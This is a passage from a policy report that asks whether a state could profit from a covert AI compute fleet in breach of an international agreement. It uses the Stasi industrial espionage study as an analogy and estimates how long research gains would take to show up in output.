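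The Stasi might have sent its spies to industries that were about to catch up anyway. To check this, Glitz and Meyersson looked at what happened when productive informants stopped reporting. They argue that these informants mostly stopped for reasons such as retirement or losing a job. The effect estimated this way was more than twice as large, although the difference was not statistically significant. They also found no general link between the Stasi's information and West Germany's productivity gaps with 18 other developed countries, which had not received that information.

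The size of the total effect is less certain than its direction. The working paper's estimate, 0.061 on a logarithmic scale, is less than half the published one. It means East German productivity would have been about 6% lower without spying. Over the 19 years from 1970 to 1989, the two estimates imply that spying added 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth (own arithmetic). Both estimates cover only industry, and services and farming may have gained much less.

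Two of the findings support the idea that a small covert fleet could be valuable. First, most of the benefit seems to have come from a few excellent pieces of information. The Stasi gave its top rating to only 2.8% of the items it graded, and these had by far the largest effect. Items with low ratings also seemed to help, however, so the ratings may not be a reliable guide. Second, the effort was cheap. The Stasi department in charge had about 260 full-time staff in 1988, while Glitz and Meyersson put the benefit that year at around 7.3 billion Deutsche Mark. They cite budgets of tens of millions of marks for the whole foreign intelligence branch, but advise caution about these figures.

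Spying helped most in industries where East Germany was already close to West Germany's level, presumably because its engineers could use what they received better. It also reduced East Germany's own patenting. In an interview quoted by OODA Loop, a technology and security news site, Meyersson calls espionage "a way to keep up", not a way to become a world leader. Even with the stolen technology, East German productivity in 1989 was only about 35% of West Germany's (this report's calculation).

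Historians disagree about whether the program succeeded. According to Georgia Tech's *Cold War Espionage Paid Off* (2017), Kristie Macrakis, who spent more than a decade studying Stasi databases, had argued that the espionage ultimately failed. She welcomed the new calculations but wanted to see how individual companies had used what they received. Zatlin, in *Out of Sight*, uses the career of one of East Germany's most capable spies to question the Stasi's economic importance. The Soviet Union had even more trouble with stolen technology, which often led to dead ends, according to The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth?* (2017).

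The comparison with AI is weakest on the cost of experiments. East Germany copied technology that already worked, after West German companies had paid for the failed attempts. A covert model's inventions would be untested, so the state would have to pay for the failures itself. However, a model could answer engineers' questions and help them adapt an invention to their own factories, which a stolen document cannot do. The study is good evidence that secret knowledge can raise national productivity, but not that AI can produce such knowledge.

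### How inventions reach other countries

The East German case also shows how quickly a country can lose exclusive use of an invention. By 1970, East German engineers had obtained and copied more than a dozen Western computers, including the IBM 360. Rivals could also copy products designed by a covert model, especially if the state exported them. A production process is easier to protect because it can stay inside a factory, but informants in West German companies passed on processes too.

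A country can still use its invention after others copy it. Glitz and Meyersson found no significant effect of the spying on West Germany's own productivity growth, though the two countries hardly competed in the same markets. A violator would probably keep most of the absolute gain but lose its lead. If a rival copied a 1% improvement after five years, both countries would be 1% richer from then on, and the violator's only advantage would be the extra income it had earned in those five years.

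However, if inspectors shut down a covert fleet that has spent five years on research, the country still has the designs, whereas the extra output from ordinary work ends when the fleet is shut down. A state might therefore accept a higher risk of discovery for research than for ordinary work, unless the agreement's penalties were large enough to cancel the gain.

### How long the gains would take

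If each result took five years to go through testing, approval and construction, a fleet of 100,000 chips working only on research would add nothing to American output for the first five years. If AI could do everything a researcher does, the gain would pass 1% about six years after the start in the optimistic case and about eight in the cautious one. If it could do only the reasoning tasks, the cautious case would take about twelve years (own arithmetic, with an assumed delay). These dates assume the country would otherwise have no comparable AI. But permitted models would already be making some of the same discoveries, which would reduce the gain.

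For a state that wants results within about five years, the first premise therefore holds in most industries. Software and trading are the main exceptions, and neither seems large enough to transform a big economy. Over ten years or more, the premise is much weaker, because using 100,000 chips for research could plausibly produce a gain that would take 180,000 or more chips doing ordinary work. That depends on each chip supporting many digital researchers, which the evidence from 2026 does not yet show.

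With the same delay, a fleet of 10,000 chips would still raise American output by only 0.2% to 0.3% after ten years at the central rate, even if AI could do all of a researcher's work (own arithmetic). To reach 1%, the fleet's inventions would have to be far more valuable than those of human researchers on average. A model much better than any scientist might manage that, but the state would be betting on a few discoveries it could not predict.
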